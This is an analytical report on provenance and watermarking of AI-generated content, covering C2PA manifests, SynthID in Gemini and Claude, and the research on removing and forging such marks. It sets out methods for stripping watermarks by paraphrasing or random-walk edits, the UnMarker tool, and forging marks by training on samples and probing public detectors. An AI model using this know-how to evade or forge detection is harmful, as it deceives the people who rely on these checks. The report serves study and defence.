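From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. Young and colleagues worry that the wording also covers ordinary unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. Unsigned metadata is good enough for labelling the output of a cooperative AI company, which is the use IPTC has in mind, but it is a poor basis for telling the public that a photograph is real.

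### Recovering a lost manifest

Microsoft proposes storing a copy of the manifest so that it can be recovered if a platform strips the original. In the design that Young and colleagues describe, an AI service signs a manifest for each image, saves a copy in a database called a manifest store, and embeds a watermark containing an identification number in the image. If the manifest is missing, a validator can read the number from the pixels, fetch the stored copy and compare its hash with the file. If the watermark is gone too, the validator can search a database of fingerprints instead.

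The researchers worked through 60 combinations of results that the three methods could give, including attacks and technical errors. They assumed that the image was generated and signed in a well-protected data centre. Twenty of the combinations earned the rating "high confidence", and they fall into two situations. Either the manifest is still attached, its signature is valid and the hash matches, or the manifest is missing but the watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file.

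A fingerprint match alone is never enough, because different pictures can have the same fingerprint and attackers can alter a picture to cause or prevent a match. A person therefore has to look at the result. A watermark without a matching hash isn't enough either, because only the hash proves that the file is an exact copy.

This limits how useful recovery is on social media. Platforms often compress what users upload, and compression changes the hash. The watermark may survive and lead to the correct manifest, but the validator can't tell from the hash whether the platform compressed the picture or someone painted a person out of it. Under Microsoft's rules, both cases are low confidence. The proposal fully restores a record only if someone removed the manifest and left the rest of the file unchanged.

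Young and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that platforms sign their own manifests when they change a file after upload. The viewer would then have an exact hash again, along with the platform's signed account of its changes. But this depends on the same platforms whose failure to keep manifests made a recovery system necessary.

The study recommends that public checking tools consider displaying only high-confidence results and leave weaker evidence to investigators, who know how it can mislead. The researchers acknowledge that most files would produce no result for now. Their caution is credible partly because it runs against their interests. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, and Jenks, who chairs the coalition, co-wrote the study.

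Even a high-confidence result doesn't show that the signer's statements are true. Microsoft can vouch for them when its own servers generated and signed the image, but not when the manifest comes from a personal computer whose owner can replace any of its software. The method therefore works best for AI companies that want to identify their own output, and doesn't help with images from open models that add neither a manifest nor a watermark.

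Malicious software on a viewer's computer can also corrupt the check by intercepting a sound validator's result and displaying a different one. Young and colleagues consider this easier to deal with than false signing, since owners who tamper with their own validator deceive only themselves. That offers little reassurance to a newsroom with an intruder on its network, because the intruder could tamper with the validator to deceive the staff.

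### Reversal attacks

Attackers can also exploit how people read provenance labels. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real.

In their first example, an attacker takes a genuine photograph and uses an AI tool to make a tiny, irrelevant change. The tool signs the result and correctly records that AI modified part of it. A platform then shows only a short label, such as "AI-generated or modified", and viewers dismiss a picture of a real event. The attack works without a forged signature or false statement because the label doesn't distinguish a retouched corner from an invented scene. A politician could use it to discredit an incriminating photograph without having to dispute what the photograph shows.

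Microsoft's remedy is to show viewers more of the record, including a thumbnail of the original and the area that the AI changed, so that they could judge whether the edit mattered. This works only if the platform still has the manifest, because a validator that reads only the watermark can detect that AI was involved but not where. Nemecek and colleagues' joint check wouldn't help here, since the manifest and the watermark agree.

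In the reverse attack, the attacker takes an AI-generated image, removes its manifest and watermark, and uses a stolen certificate to sign it as a camera photograph. A validator with an up-to-date trust list can reject the certificate once someone has reported the theft. Until then, even a validator that displays only high-confidence results may present the image as genuine. The defence is weaker still because checking for revocation is optional.

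In a third example, a real photograph is given a false date. If the camera recorded the date in unsigned metadata, an attacker can change it to present an old disaster as current, or a current one as old. Young and colleagues sensibly would have validators ignore unsigned metadata altogether, but that doesn't cover the replaced timestamps and locations that Golaszewski and colleagues demonstrated, which appeared beside valid signatures. A validator would also need to know which parts of a signed file the signature leaves unprotected.

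If someone else signs a photographer's real picture as AI-generated, the photographer's best evidence is the original record. Young and colleagues suggest that photographers could one day deposit their manifests in a shared system, where anyone could find the original and its signing date. Nobody has built such a system yet, and Young and colleagues leave open whether it should be one central collection or many connected ones.

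## The text watermark in Claude and Gemini

Signed metadata is stored with a file, so it is lost when someone pastes a chatbot's answer into an email. Google and Anthropic therefore hide a mark in the model's choice of words. Gemini's text has carried such a mark since 2024, and Claude's since August 2026. The attacker here is whoever holds the text after the model has written it. This could be a student who wants to hand in an essay as their own work and can change any word of it first.

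### How SynthID-Text picks a word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" are both likely and the choice between them hardly matters to the reader.

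Google DeepMind's method, SynthID-Text, ties this draw to a secret key. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe three steps:

1. The program hashes the key together with the last four tokens. The result is a seed, a number that looks random but that anyone with the key can compute again from the text.
2. The seed gives every candidate token a score of 0 or 1 in each of several layers. Without the key, these scores look like coin tosses.
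3. The program draws candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can turn up several times, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the token with the higher first-layer score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners meet again under the second-layer scores, and so on until one token remains. That token becomes the next word.

A three-layer tournament needs eight candidates. The researchers generally used 30 layers, which would require more than a billion candidates per word, so a practical program calculates the tournament's effect on the probabilities instead of running it.

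Readers don't notice the watermark because it leaves each word's average probability unchanged, as a single-layer example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. If only "overcast" scores 1, it wins unless both draws are "grey", so its chance rises to 84%. If only "grey" scores 1, "overcast" wins only when both draws are "overcast", which happens 36% of the time. If both words score 1 or both score 0, its chance stays at 60%. These four cases are equally likely, and their average is 60%, the model's original probability. But the winning word has a score of 1 in 62% of cases, compared with 50% without the watermark, and a detector can pick up that excess over a long text.

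If the model is 99% sure of the next word, the same calculation gives 50.5%, which leaves almost nothing to detect. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next.

Google compared about 20 million marked and unmarked live Gemini responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Gemini uses matches between two candidates. Matches between more candidates would leave a stronger mark but lower the quality of the text.

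### Detection and the effect of rewriting

The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It recomputes the scores of the words in the text and averages them. In unmarked text the average should be close to 0.5. With $T$ words and $m$ layers there are $mT$ scores, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, so their average has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{mT}$. The distance from 0.5, counted in standard deviations, is

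$$z = 2\sqrt{mT}\,(\text{average} - 0.5).$$

Suppose $m = 30$ and marked text averages 0.52, a figure invented for this example. A 200-word passage then gives $z \approx 3.1$, which about 1 in 1,000 unmarked passages would reach. A 50-word passage gives $z \approx 1.5$, which about 1 in 16 unmarked passages would reach.

Replacing a word removes its score. It also scrambles the scores of the next four words, because their seeds depend on it. If someone replaces a share $p$ of the words, scattered at random, a score survives only if its own word and the four before it are all unchanged. The probability of that is $(1-p)^5$, and the other scores go back to averaging 0.5:

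$$\text{average} = 0.5 + 0.02\,(1-p)^5$$

The table continues the invented example. It assumes that the detector has a 1% false-alarm rate, which puts the threshold at $z = 2.33$, and that scores vary as much in marked text as in unmarked text.

| Marked text | Average score | z | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unchanged | 0.520 | 3.1 | 78% |
| 50 words, unchanged | 0.520 | 1.5 | 22% |
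| 200 words, 10% replaced at random | 0.512 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 200 words, 20% replaced at random | 0.507 | 1.0 | 9% |
| 200 words, one block of 40 rewritten | 0.516 | 2.4 | 54% |
| 1,000 words, 20% replaced at random | 0.507 | 2.3 | 48% |

Scattered edits weaken the watermark far more than rewriting one passage does, though a longer text makes up for some of the loss. Detection also depends on the threshold. A university that checks 1,000 honest essays at a 1% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag about ten. With a stricter threshold, it will wrongly flag fewer essays but miss more watermarked ones.

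Dathathri and colleagues add that larger or more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next words, which leaves less randomness for embedding the watermark. If that trend continues, detectors will need longer passages from better models to reach the same confidence.

### The marking rules in Europe and California

Claude has a watermark because of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2), as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text "in a machine-readable format" and to make sure that others can detect them as "artificially generated or manipulated". The technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible.

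The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The duty does not cover source code, very short sequences of characters, or the output of tools that only assist with standard editing. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The Commission has also approved a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign it can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't must do so another way and may face more requests for information. Signatories commit to offering the public free detection, according to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. Text is an exception. *The transparency of AI generated content*, a summary by the law firm PLMJ, lists watermark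 detection in free-form text among the less reliable methods that the Code reserves for specialists.

The Code also requires marks to withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks, and providers to assess threats such as removal and regeneration, according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*. How far a text watermark can meet the first requirement is disputed, so much may depend on how "technically feasible" is interpreted.

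California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, is narrower. As enacted in 2024, it requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. It doesn't cover text, so the pressure to watermark text comes from Europe.

### Claude's watermark since August 2026

Anthropic signed the Code in July 2026, one of around 190 signatories. *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, notes that the company disclosed the watermark in a help-centre update instead of a product announcement. Users can't turn the watermark off. It applies worldwide because, according to Anthropic, the company doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. A watermark limited to Europe might not satisfy the law, since the AI Act also covers providers based outside the EU if people use their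 systems' output in the EU.

The method is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic hasn't published its production settings, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), so Claude's watermark may use a different number of layers and preceding words than Google's.

By 3 December 2026, the table in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 models, from the recent Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 back to Opus 3. An earlier version showed no text watermark for several older models, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic appears to have added watermarks to these models around the time the EU's grace period ended. Six of the older models may still not mark text reliably if a developer changes the default sampling settings.

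Anthropic is fairly open about the watermark's limits. Short passages contain too little evidence to detect it. Facts, sums and much computer code leave little choice of words, though comments within code can carry the mark. Light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but a rewrite that replaces every word will. Anthropic adds that such a rewrite is arguably no longer AI-generated. That is a fair point about the wording, but an AI-generated essay that a student has paraphrased by machine is still not the student's own work.

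Even an intact mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. The mark doesn't identify the user, organisation or chat. If a person writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, the whole translation carries the mark because Claude chose every English word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press officers that using Claude to clean up, translate or format a human-drafted release could give it an AI signature. Simple proofreading is unlikely to do this, because Claude chooses only the few words it corrects.

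A missing mark proves even less. The text may come from a person, an unmarked model, another company's model with a different key, or someone who has rewritten Claude's output, so the detector cannot certify that a human wrote it.

### Removal tools and the closed detector

Developers released removal tools within days. According to The Next Web, citing Business Insider, the developer of the most popular one built the first version in about five hours, and more than 14,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub have starred it. US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose by 60% in a week. The most popular tool strips hidden characters and metadata, then rewrites the text. Only the rewriting can affect Claude's watermark, because Anthropic adds no hidden characters.

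The tool doesn't guarantee that the watermark is gone, and its users have no easy way to check. Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Eligible organisations can apply to use it, including regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Anthropic has also given access to some companies that need to check their own Claude output. It plans to widen access, but most people still can't test for the mark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

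There is a security reason for restricting access to the detector. Konrad Kollnig of Maastricht University told Business Insider that once a detection tool is public, people can use it to build tools that remove the watermark. But the restriction also harms honest people, because a student accused on the basis of the detector can't check the result, and a reader has to trust whoever ran the test. Anyone can check the signature on a photograph with a public key, but SynthID-Text uses the same secret key to mark text and to detect the mark, so Anthropic can't publish the key. Someone who had it might also be able to forge the watermark.

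The removal tools appear to be legal. The AI Act puts duties on providers and doesn't expressly ban anyone else from removing a mark. Anthropic's usage policy forbids passing off its models' output as human work, which could apply to a dishonest user but not to the tool's maker. Dmitri Roussinov of the University of Strathclyde pointed out that if a removal tool uses AI to regenerate the text, the tool's provider may have to watermark the result.

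A watermark identifies text only from companies that agree to apply one, so some people won't need to remove anything. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* predicts that determined cheats will turn to services outside the EU's reach or run open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on their own hardware. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge the same gap.

### The impossibility theorem

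Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. A watermark is strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without significantly lowering the quality of the output. The proof covers secret-key schemes such as SynthID-Text, and the attacker doesn't need to know the key or even which scheme the provider uses.

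The attacker needs two tools, which Zhang and colleagues call oracles. The quality oracle scores any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ from 0 to 1. The perturbation oracle makes a small random change to a response, and the change has a probability of at least $\epsilon_{\text{pert}}$ of not lowering the quality. The attack can still work if most changes lower the quality, as long as the quality oracle can detect them.

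The attacker uses these tools to take a random walk from the watermarked text. Each try is a random change, which the attacker keeps if the grade is no lower than the original's and discards otherwise. Each accepted change is one step. The final text doesn't have to mean the same thing as the original; for a homework essay, any essay that would earn the same grade is good enough.

The proof then needs a mixing condition. The good responses to the prompt form a graph, in which a line joins two responses if one change can turn the first into the second. The attacker must be able to reach any response from any other by passing only through good responses, and the walk must not settle into a fixed cycle. Under these conditions, after a long enough walk, the probability of ending at a given response depends only on the graph and not on the starting point. The graph does not depend on the provider's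 key.

This leaves the detector with no advantage. Its false-positive rate, $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$, is the highest probability that it flags a text unconnected with the key. After a long walk the attacker's text is almost unconnected with the key too, so

$$\Pr[\text{not detected}] \ \ge\ (1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}})(1-\epsilon_{\text{dist}}),$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ measures how far the walk still is from complete mixing. As the walk gets longer, $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ shrinks towards zero, and the chance of detection falls towards the false-positive rate. The provider can't solve this by making the detector more sensitive, because it would then flag more innocent text as well.

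The simple version of the theorem guarantees only half this success rate, because it assumes good mixing only when the starting text is of at least median quality. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the guaranteed success rate is about 45%. An extended version assumes mixing over a wider range of quality and guarantees a rate arbitrarily close to the maximum of 90%.

If a prompt has only one good answer, the walk has no other acceptable response to move to. Zhang and colleagues argue that such an answer can't carry a watermark either, because watermarking also requires many acceptable responses to choose from.

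They also tried the attack on 200-token news texts from Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with three watermarking schemes published before SynthID-Text. The average $z$ fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all below the usual threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly better than the attacked versions, but this comparison covered only texts on which the attack had succeeded.

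Zhang and colleagues think that a weak watermark, which survives only specified kinds of change, can still keep AI text out of training data and make cheating less convenient. But they expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

### The reply in "Sandcastles in the Storm"

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether the proof's assumptions hold in practice, without disputing the proof itself. They used three watermarking schemes and seven ways of changing a text, from single words to whole documents. They did not test SynthID-Text.

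To test mixing, the researchers took two different responses to the same prompt and put one of them through the random walk. They asked a language model which of the two the result had come from. If the walk had left no trace of its starting point, the model would have had to guess, and would have been right half the time. Models identified the right origin in all 4,555 tests, although the researchers needed stronger models for 53 cases that the first one failed to settle. Some of the walks had run for 1,000 steps.

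They also doubt that the map is connected. If one good answer to a prompt for a story is *Star Wars* and another is *The Lord of the Rings*, a walk that changes a few words at a time would have to pass through muddled mixtures of the two, which a strict quality oracle would reject.

To test the quality oracle, the researchers compared automatic judges with human judgements they had collected on 795 altered texts. The best judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 77.4%, which combines the share of its approvals that were right with the share of good texts it recognised. Its mistakes would add up over hundreds of steps.

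On average, the attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases. Human reviewers judged about 60% of the successfully attacked texts they examined worse than the originals, which cut the success rate to about 10%. The most successful combination of scheme and attack still reached 49% after this review, and several combinations never succeeded.

This is good evidence that the random walk is a poor way to remove a watermark, but weaker evidence that watermarks are safe. Complete mixing guarantees removal, but an attack can also succeed without it. In these experiments, the attacks erased about a quarter of the watermarks even though the models could still trace every text to its origin. A paraphrased essay may obviously derive from the original and still contain none of the watermark's statistical pattern.

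The finding about quality judges may also soon be out of date. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that better judges could make the attacks viable, and the judges they tested were models from 2025 or earlier. They also relied on ten volunteer reviewers, who examined at most 20 texts for each combination.

Both papers assume that the attacker's own models are weaker than the watermarked one. This excludes the simplest attack, in which the attacker ignores the watermarked text and generates new text with their own model. A free open-weight model is already good enough to write an ordinary school essay, so the assumption makes more sense for tasks that only the best models can do.

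The 2025 experiments also support keeping the detector closed. When the attacker could watch the detection score and stop at its lowest point, the average success rate before human review rose from 26% to 36%.

### Removal tests on SynthID-Text

In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested SynthID-Text itself. They generated watermarked answers to 100 writing prompts and altered them automatically in nine ways, including word-level edits, translation into another language and back, and paraphrasing by a language model. An attack on one text took about six minutes on a single consumer graphics card. By their measure, the attacks removed the watermark in only 2% to 14% of cases.

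Ng and colleagues' measure of success makes the watermark look harder to remove than it is. It counts an attack as successful only if the average score falls below 0.5. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, so even a perfect removal method would count as successful only about half the time.

Their other figures allow a rough estimate of how many edited texts a detector would miss. Marked texts averaged 0.563. Unmarked ones averaged 0.501, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so a detector that allowed 1% false alarms would set its threshold near 0.522. Word-level edits lowered the marked texts' averages to between 0.510 and 0.514. If the scores follow a bell curve, the detector would miss roughly 80% to 90% of the edited texts.

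But most of those texts had enough grammatical errors to embarrass whoever submitted them, with the count rising from about two per text to between five and 24. Translation and the better paraphrasing models preserved or improved the grammar, but on the same estimate the detector would miss only about 15% to 40% of their output. The AI researcher Raschka, in *Claude text watermarking*, expected this kind of trade-off because an attacker who doesn't know which words carry the mark has to change many words, which can make the text worse. The paraphrasing models in the test were old and small, though, so a current model would probably evade the detector more often and produce cleaner grammar.

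Ng and colleagues also tested a scheme that lets anyone check the watermark without a secret key, which would solve the problem of the closed detector. All nine attacks removed this watermark every time. Its detector has to recover an exact digital signature from the wording, so small changes to the text destroy the watermark, whereas SynthID-Text only needs an average score to stay high.

After a successful removal, nothing in the text shows that it carried a watermark. The provider could still catch the attacker if it kept a copy of everything its model wrote and searched them for matches. Dathathri and colleagues mention this approach, which would keep the evidence out of the attacker's reach. But the provider would have to store every user's conversations, and Anthropic chose a watermark that carries no information about users.

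## Google's image watermark and the forging of watermarks

In April 2026, a software developer who goes by Aloshdenny published code for attacking the image version of Google's SynthID watermark. This version hides its signal in an image's pixels, while the text version uses the choice of words. Aloshdenny said he could strip the watermark from AI-generated images and insert it into other pictures. According to Weatherbed's *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* in The Verge, he needed 200 images from Gemini and some signal processing, but no inside access to Google's system. A Google spokesperson responded, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks."

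The two sides disagreed less than these statements suggest. The developer admitted that he had never managed to delete the watermark and could only make the decoder fail to read it. That may be enough for someone who wants a fake to pass a check. Google denied that the tool works "systematically", which leaves open the possibility that it works some of the time.

Weatherbed had not tried the tool and could not vouch for it. She judged that nobody had cracked SynthID well enough for an unskilled person to download a program and remove or add the watermark. The claim about insertion received the least scrutiny, because Google's published answer dealt only with removal. Outsiders could have tested both claims with Google's checker, which Google had opened to all users of the Gemini app in November 2025 (*How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). In July 2026, Ars Technica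 agreed with Google about removal in the headline of *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026), but added that the watermark doesn't solve AI misinformation. Insertion is a separate problem, because a watermark that is hard to remove can still be easy to copy.

A weakness in SynthID would now affect a large share of the world's AI-generated pictures. Google had marked 20 billion pieces of content by November 2025. The total was over 100 billion images and videos by May 2026 (InfoQ, 2026) and had passed 180 billion by October, along with 240,000 years of audio (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*).

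Other companies have also adopted SynthID. In May 2026 OpenAI began adding it to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface. OpenAI already attached C2PA manifests, and added the watermark as a backup for files that lose them. Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao also use SynthID, and Google says its detector will support Apple soon. As more companies share one method, a single detector becomes more useful, and an attacker gains more from defeating it.

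### UnMarker

A team at the University of Waterloo had already presented a more general removal tool, UnMarker, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. The April developer studied one company's watermark, but UnMarker's user doesn't need to know which watermark an image carries, or whether it has one, and doesn't need to consult a detector.

The researchers' explanation for why this is possible applies to image watermarks in general. A watermark has to be invisible, so it can't change the picture much. It also has to survive cropping and lower resolution, so it can't depend on details that those operations destroy. Urs Hengartner, one of the researchers, says in the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* that these two requirements "constrain the possible designs for watermarks significantly". An attacker who doesn't know the scheme or its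 key can therefore still disturb the kinds of signal that any such watermark must use.

In the team's tests, UnMarker worked more than 50% of the time, including on SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature. At that rate, an attacker has a good chance against widely used watermarks but may well fail on the particular image they care about. The rate is too low to support the university's announcement that the tool can remove any AI image watermark. The tests also predate the 2026 versions of Google's image models, and Google may have strengthened SynthID since.

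Someone who tries to remove a watermark without using a detector also can't tell whether it worked. That uncertainty deters a person who plans to publish one important fake much more than a person who publishes thousands.

### Why forgery can do more harm

Removing a watermark from a fake makes it look like the output of the many image generators that never add one, so the viewer loses a clue but isn't given false evidence. Forging a watermark does create false evidence, which an attacker can use against two kinds of victim.

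A forged watermark can harm the AI provider whose watermark it imitates. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Multi-Key Watermarking* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who writes text that promotes violence or denies historical events, then adds a provider's watermark to it. The detector attributes the text to the provider's model, even though the model would have refused to write it. The provider may lose its reputation and face legal claims or questions from regulators.

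Forged watermarks can also harm anyone who relies on a genuine picture. In July 2026 a fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell in hospital spread across several platforms. Its SynthID watermark survived in screenshots that people shared, which helped to expose the fake, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. As such checks succeed more often, people will trust them more, and a watermark planted on a real photograph of a crime or an atrocity could more easily discredit it.

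Removal is probably more common than forgery, since most people who make fakes want them to pass as real. But a missing watermark was never good evidence that a picture was genuine. Forgery makes a detected watermark less reliable, and detection is the only result that people have good reason to trust.

### Learning a watermark from samples

A watermark has to remain readable after someone compresses or edits the content, so its detector looks for a statistical pattern that recurs across the provider's output. Anyone who collects enough of that output may be able to learn the pattern and reproduce it without learning the key. A digital signature doesn't have this weakness because it depends on every bit of the file, so seeing a million valid signatures doesn't help an attacker forge another.

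Aremu and colleagues call a watermark unforgeable if an attacker with realistic computing power but no key cannot produce content that passes the detector without coming from the marked model. They note that many existing schemes prioritize robustness or a low rate of missed marks over unforgeability.

The watermark's robustness can also mislead people when nobody has copied the pattern. If someone paints something new into an image from Gemini, the watermark may well survive, as its designers intended. The detector then correctly reports Google's watermark on a picture that Google's model didn't make in that form. Google's sample result includes a warning that the file may have changed since the company marked it.

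To measure how easily an attacker can learn a watermark, the researchers used an open language model, Mistral-7B, as the provider's model. They marked its text with an older scheme, in which a secret key sorts the possible next words into "green" and "red" lists and the model favours the green ones. The attacker trained a model on samples of the marked text and used it to answer harmful requests. The researchers counted a forgery as successful only if the answer was harmful and the detector found the watermark in it.

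With 100 sample answers, the attacker succeeded at most 9% of the time. With 10,000, the rate rose to 79% for an attacker who had the provider's model, and to 63% for one who had only a smaller model from another company. When the forged answers didn't have to be harmful, success rates reached 100%. Ten thousand answers is a modest number for a commercial chatbot, so a provider can't rely on usage limits alone to stop a patient attacker.

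Forging image watermarks took far fewer samples. The researchers tested Tree-Ring, which hides a pattern in the random noise an image generator starts from. With five watermarked images, every forgery succeeded.

These results make the developer's April claim about inserting the watermark more plausible than his word alone would, because he too worked from a collection of samples. Google has not published a test that would rule the claim out. But the results don't show that anyone can forge SynthID, because the tests covered neither SynthID-Text nor Google's image watermark.

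### A random key for each output

Aremu and colleagues propose a defence that can be added to an existing watermark. The provider holds several secret keys, say four, and picks one at random for each answer or image. The detector tests for all four. It classifies the content as genuine if it finds exactly one key's watermark, as not produced by the provider's model if it finds none, and as forged if it finds two or more.

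The defence works because an attacker who collects samples can't tell which key marked each one. A model trained on all the samples learns a mixture of four patterns, and its forgeries tend to trigger several keys at once. If the attacker weakens the imitation to avoid this, the forgeries may trigger no key.

The researchers turn this into a limit on the attacker's chances. Suppose there are $r$ keys, and a forgery triggers each one with the same probability $q$, independently of the others. There are $r$ ways to choose the key that responds, and the other $r-1$ must stay silent, so

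$$\Pr[\text{exactly one key}] = r\,q\,(1-q)^{r-1} \ \le\ \left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)^{r-1}.$$

The attacker does best when $q = 1/r$, so that a forgery triggers one key on average. The limit is then 50% with two keys and 42% with four, and it falls towards $1/e$, or about 37%, as the number of keys grows. It doesn't depend on how many samples the attacker has collected, which is the main advance over earlier proposals to use several keys. But the limit is still high for a security guarantee, and adding keys beyond the first few barely lowers it.

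Real attackers succeeded much less often than the limit allows, because they could not control $q$ precisely and their forgeries tended to trigger several keys at once. Across four versions of the green-and-red watermark, using four keys cut the forgery success rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 68–80% to 15–26%. When the provider also picked at random among the four versions, the rate fell to 9%. For images, the rate fell from 100% to 2%.

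In this test, attackers with more marked images did worse. The 2% success rate applies only to those who had 200 or more, while those with five succeeded 45% of the time, slightly above the theoretical limit for four keys. The experiment had only ten runs, so the excess may be chance, but there is also a likely reason for it. The proof assumes that the attacker is equally likely to trigger any of the four keys, and a handful of images will seldom contain them in equal numbers.

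The same assumption fails completely for attacks that copy a watermark from a single image. Such a forgery contains only the key that marked the original, so the detector finds exactly one key and accepts the forgery. Aremu and colleagues show this with an attack that other researchers published in 2025, and state that their defence offers no protection against it. They attribute the failure to Tree-Ring's pattern, which varies too little from one image to the next, and say that designing image watermarks to resist such attacks is an open problem.

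They also tested an attacker who knew which key had marked some of the samples. This attacker succeeded 6% of the time with 100 labelled samples per key and 59% with 500, levelling off at 65% with 5,000. The researchers consider this attacker unrealistically well informed, which seems fair as long as the provider never reveals which key it used. A later version, *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, states its main guarantee in the abstract on the condition that attackers cannot easily distinguish one key's watermarks from another's.

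Extra keys also make removal easier. Each key adds another chance of a false alarm, so the provider must set a stricter threshold for each one. With four keys, the provider can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1% only by holding each key to about 0.25%. The detector then misses faint watermarks that a single-key detector would have caught.

The detector could also mistake an honest user's document for a forgery. If a student pastes two of a chatbot's answers into one document, the answers will have different keys three times out of four. The detector may then find both keys and flag the document, although the provider's model wrote all of it. The provider could test passages separately, but shorter passages contain weaker watermarks.

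### Public detectors

The multi-key defence assumes that the attacker has no access to the detector, which is no longer realistic for images. On 7 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone, having previously limited it to journalists, other media professionals and researchers. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents the detector as a way to identify images, video and audio from Google's AI and from its partners' tools. Google's other checks, in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app, handle more than a million requests a day. OpenAI also offers a public checker, which developers can build into their own software.

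This helps honest people a great deal. A local newspaper can check a suspicious picture without asking Google for special access, and a photographer accused of using AI can run the same test as the accuser. Most people have no such way to check text for Claude's watermark.

But attackers can use the same tools to test their work. Forgers benefit most, because the limit that Aremu and colleagues proved applies to each attempt separately. Suppose each forgery has a 2% chance of passing and a forger can check 50 independent attempts. The chance that at least one passes is

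$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

Real attempts would probably fail for similar reasons, so 50 of them would help the attacker less than calculated here. The calculation still shows that a low success rate offers much less protection once the attacker can see the result of each attempt.

Providers can reduce the risk without closing the detector. Google's website requires people to sign in, which should let Google limit or notice repeated checks of nearly identical files. Its published sample gives a verdict, which reveals less than the numerical scores that helped attackers in Harel-Canada and colleagues' text experiments. Repeated checks are harder to limit or notice on an interface for developers, because honest customers also run automated checks in large numbers.

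The case for public detectors looks stronger for images than for text. UnMarker removed watermarks without using a detector, so keeping the detector secret only partly protects against removal, while a newsroom without access has no other way to check for the watermark. The case is weaker where forgery is the main worry, because someone who wants to discredit one important photograph can keep trying until a forged watermark works.

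### A detected watermark as evidence

Google's sample wording for a positive result is that the media "was made or edited with Google AI", and Constantin points out that the result doesn't distinguish between the two. A reversal attack can exploit this by giving a true photograph a trivial AI edit to discredit it. The watermark is then genuine, so a defence against forgery would not help.

The software around the detector can also fail. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini gave contradictory answers about the same video. If a user uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini appeared to repeat its result for the first file when asked about later ones. A fact-checker could have called a real photograph fake because the first file in the chat carried a watermark. Google told the site on 16 July that it had fixed the problem.

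A more serious case followed in October, two weeks after the public launch. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector had classified five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted them denied it. Their denials don't prove that the detector was wrong, since someone else could have edited the images without telling them. But Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests it accepted that something was wrong. If these were mistakes, they could have happened without anyone forging a watermark.

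Negative results deserve even less weight, as with text. In July, according to Constantin, Reuters found that Meta's tool failed to recognise fakes from Meta's own image generator after someone had cropped them.

How much a positive result should count depends on how often a real photograph would produce one. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\Pr[\text{mark detected} \mid \text{AI-generated}]}{\Pr[\text{mark detected} \mid \text{real photograph}]}.$$

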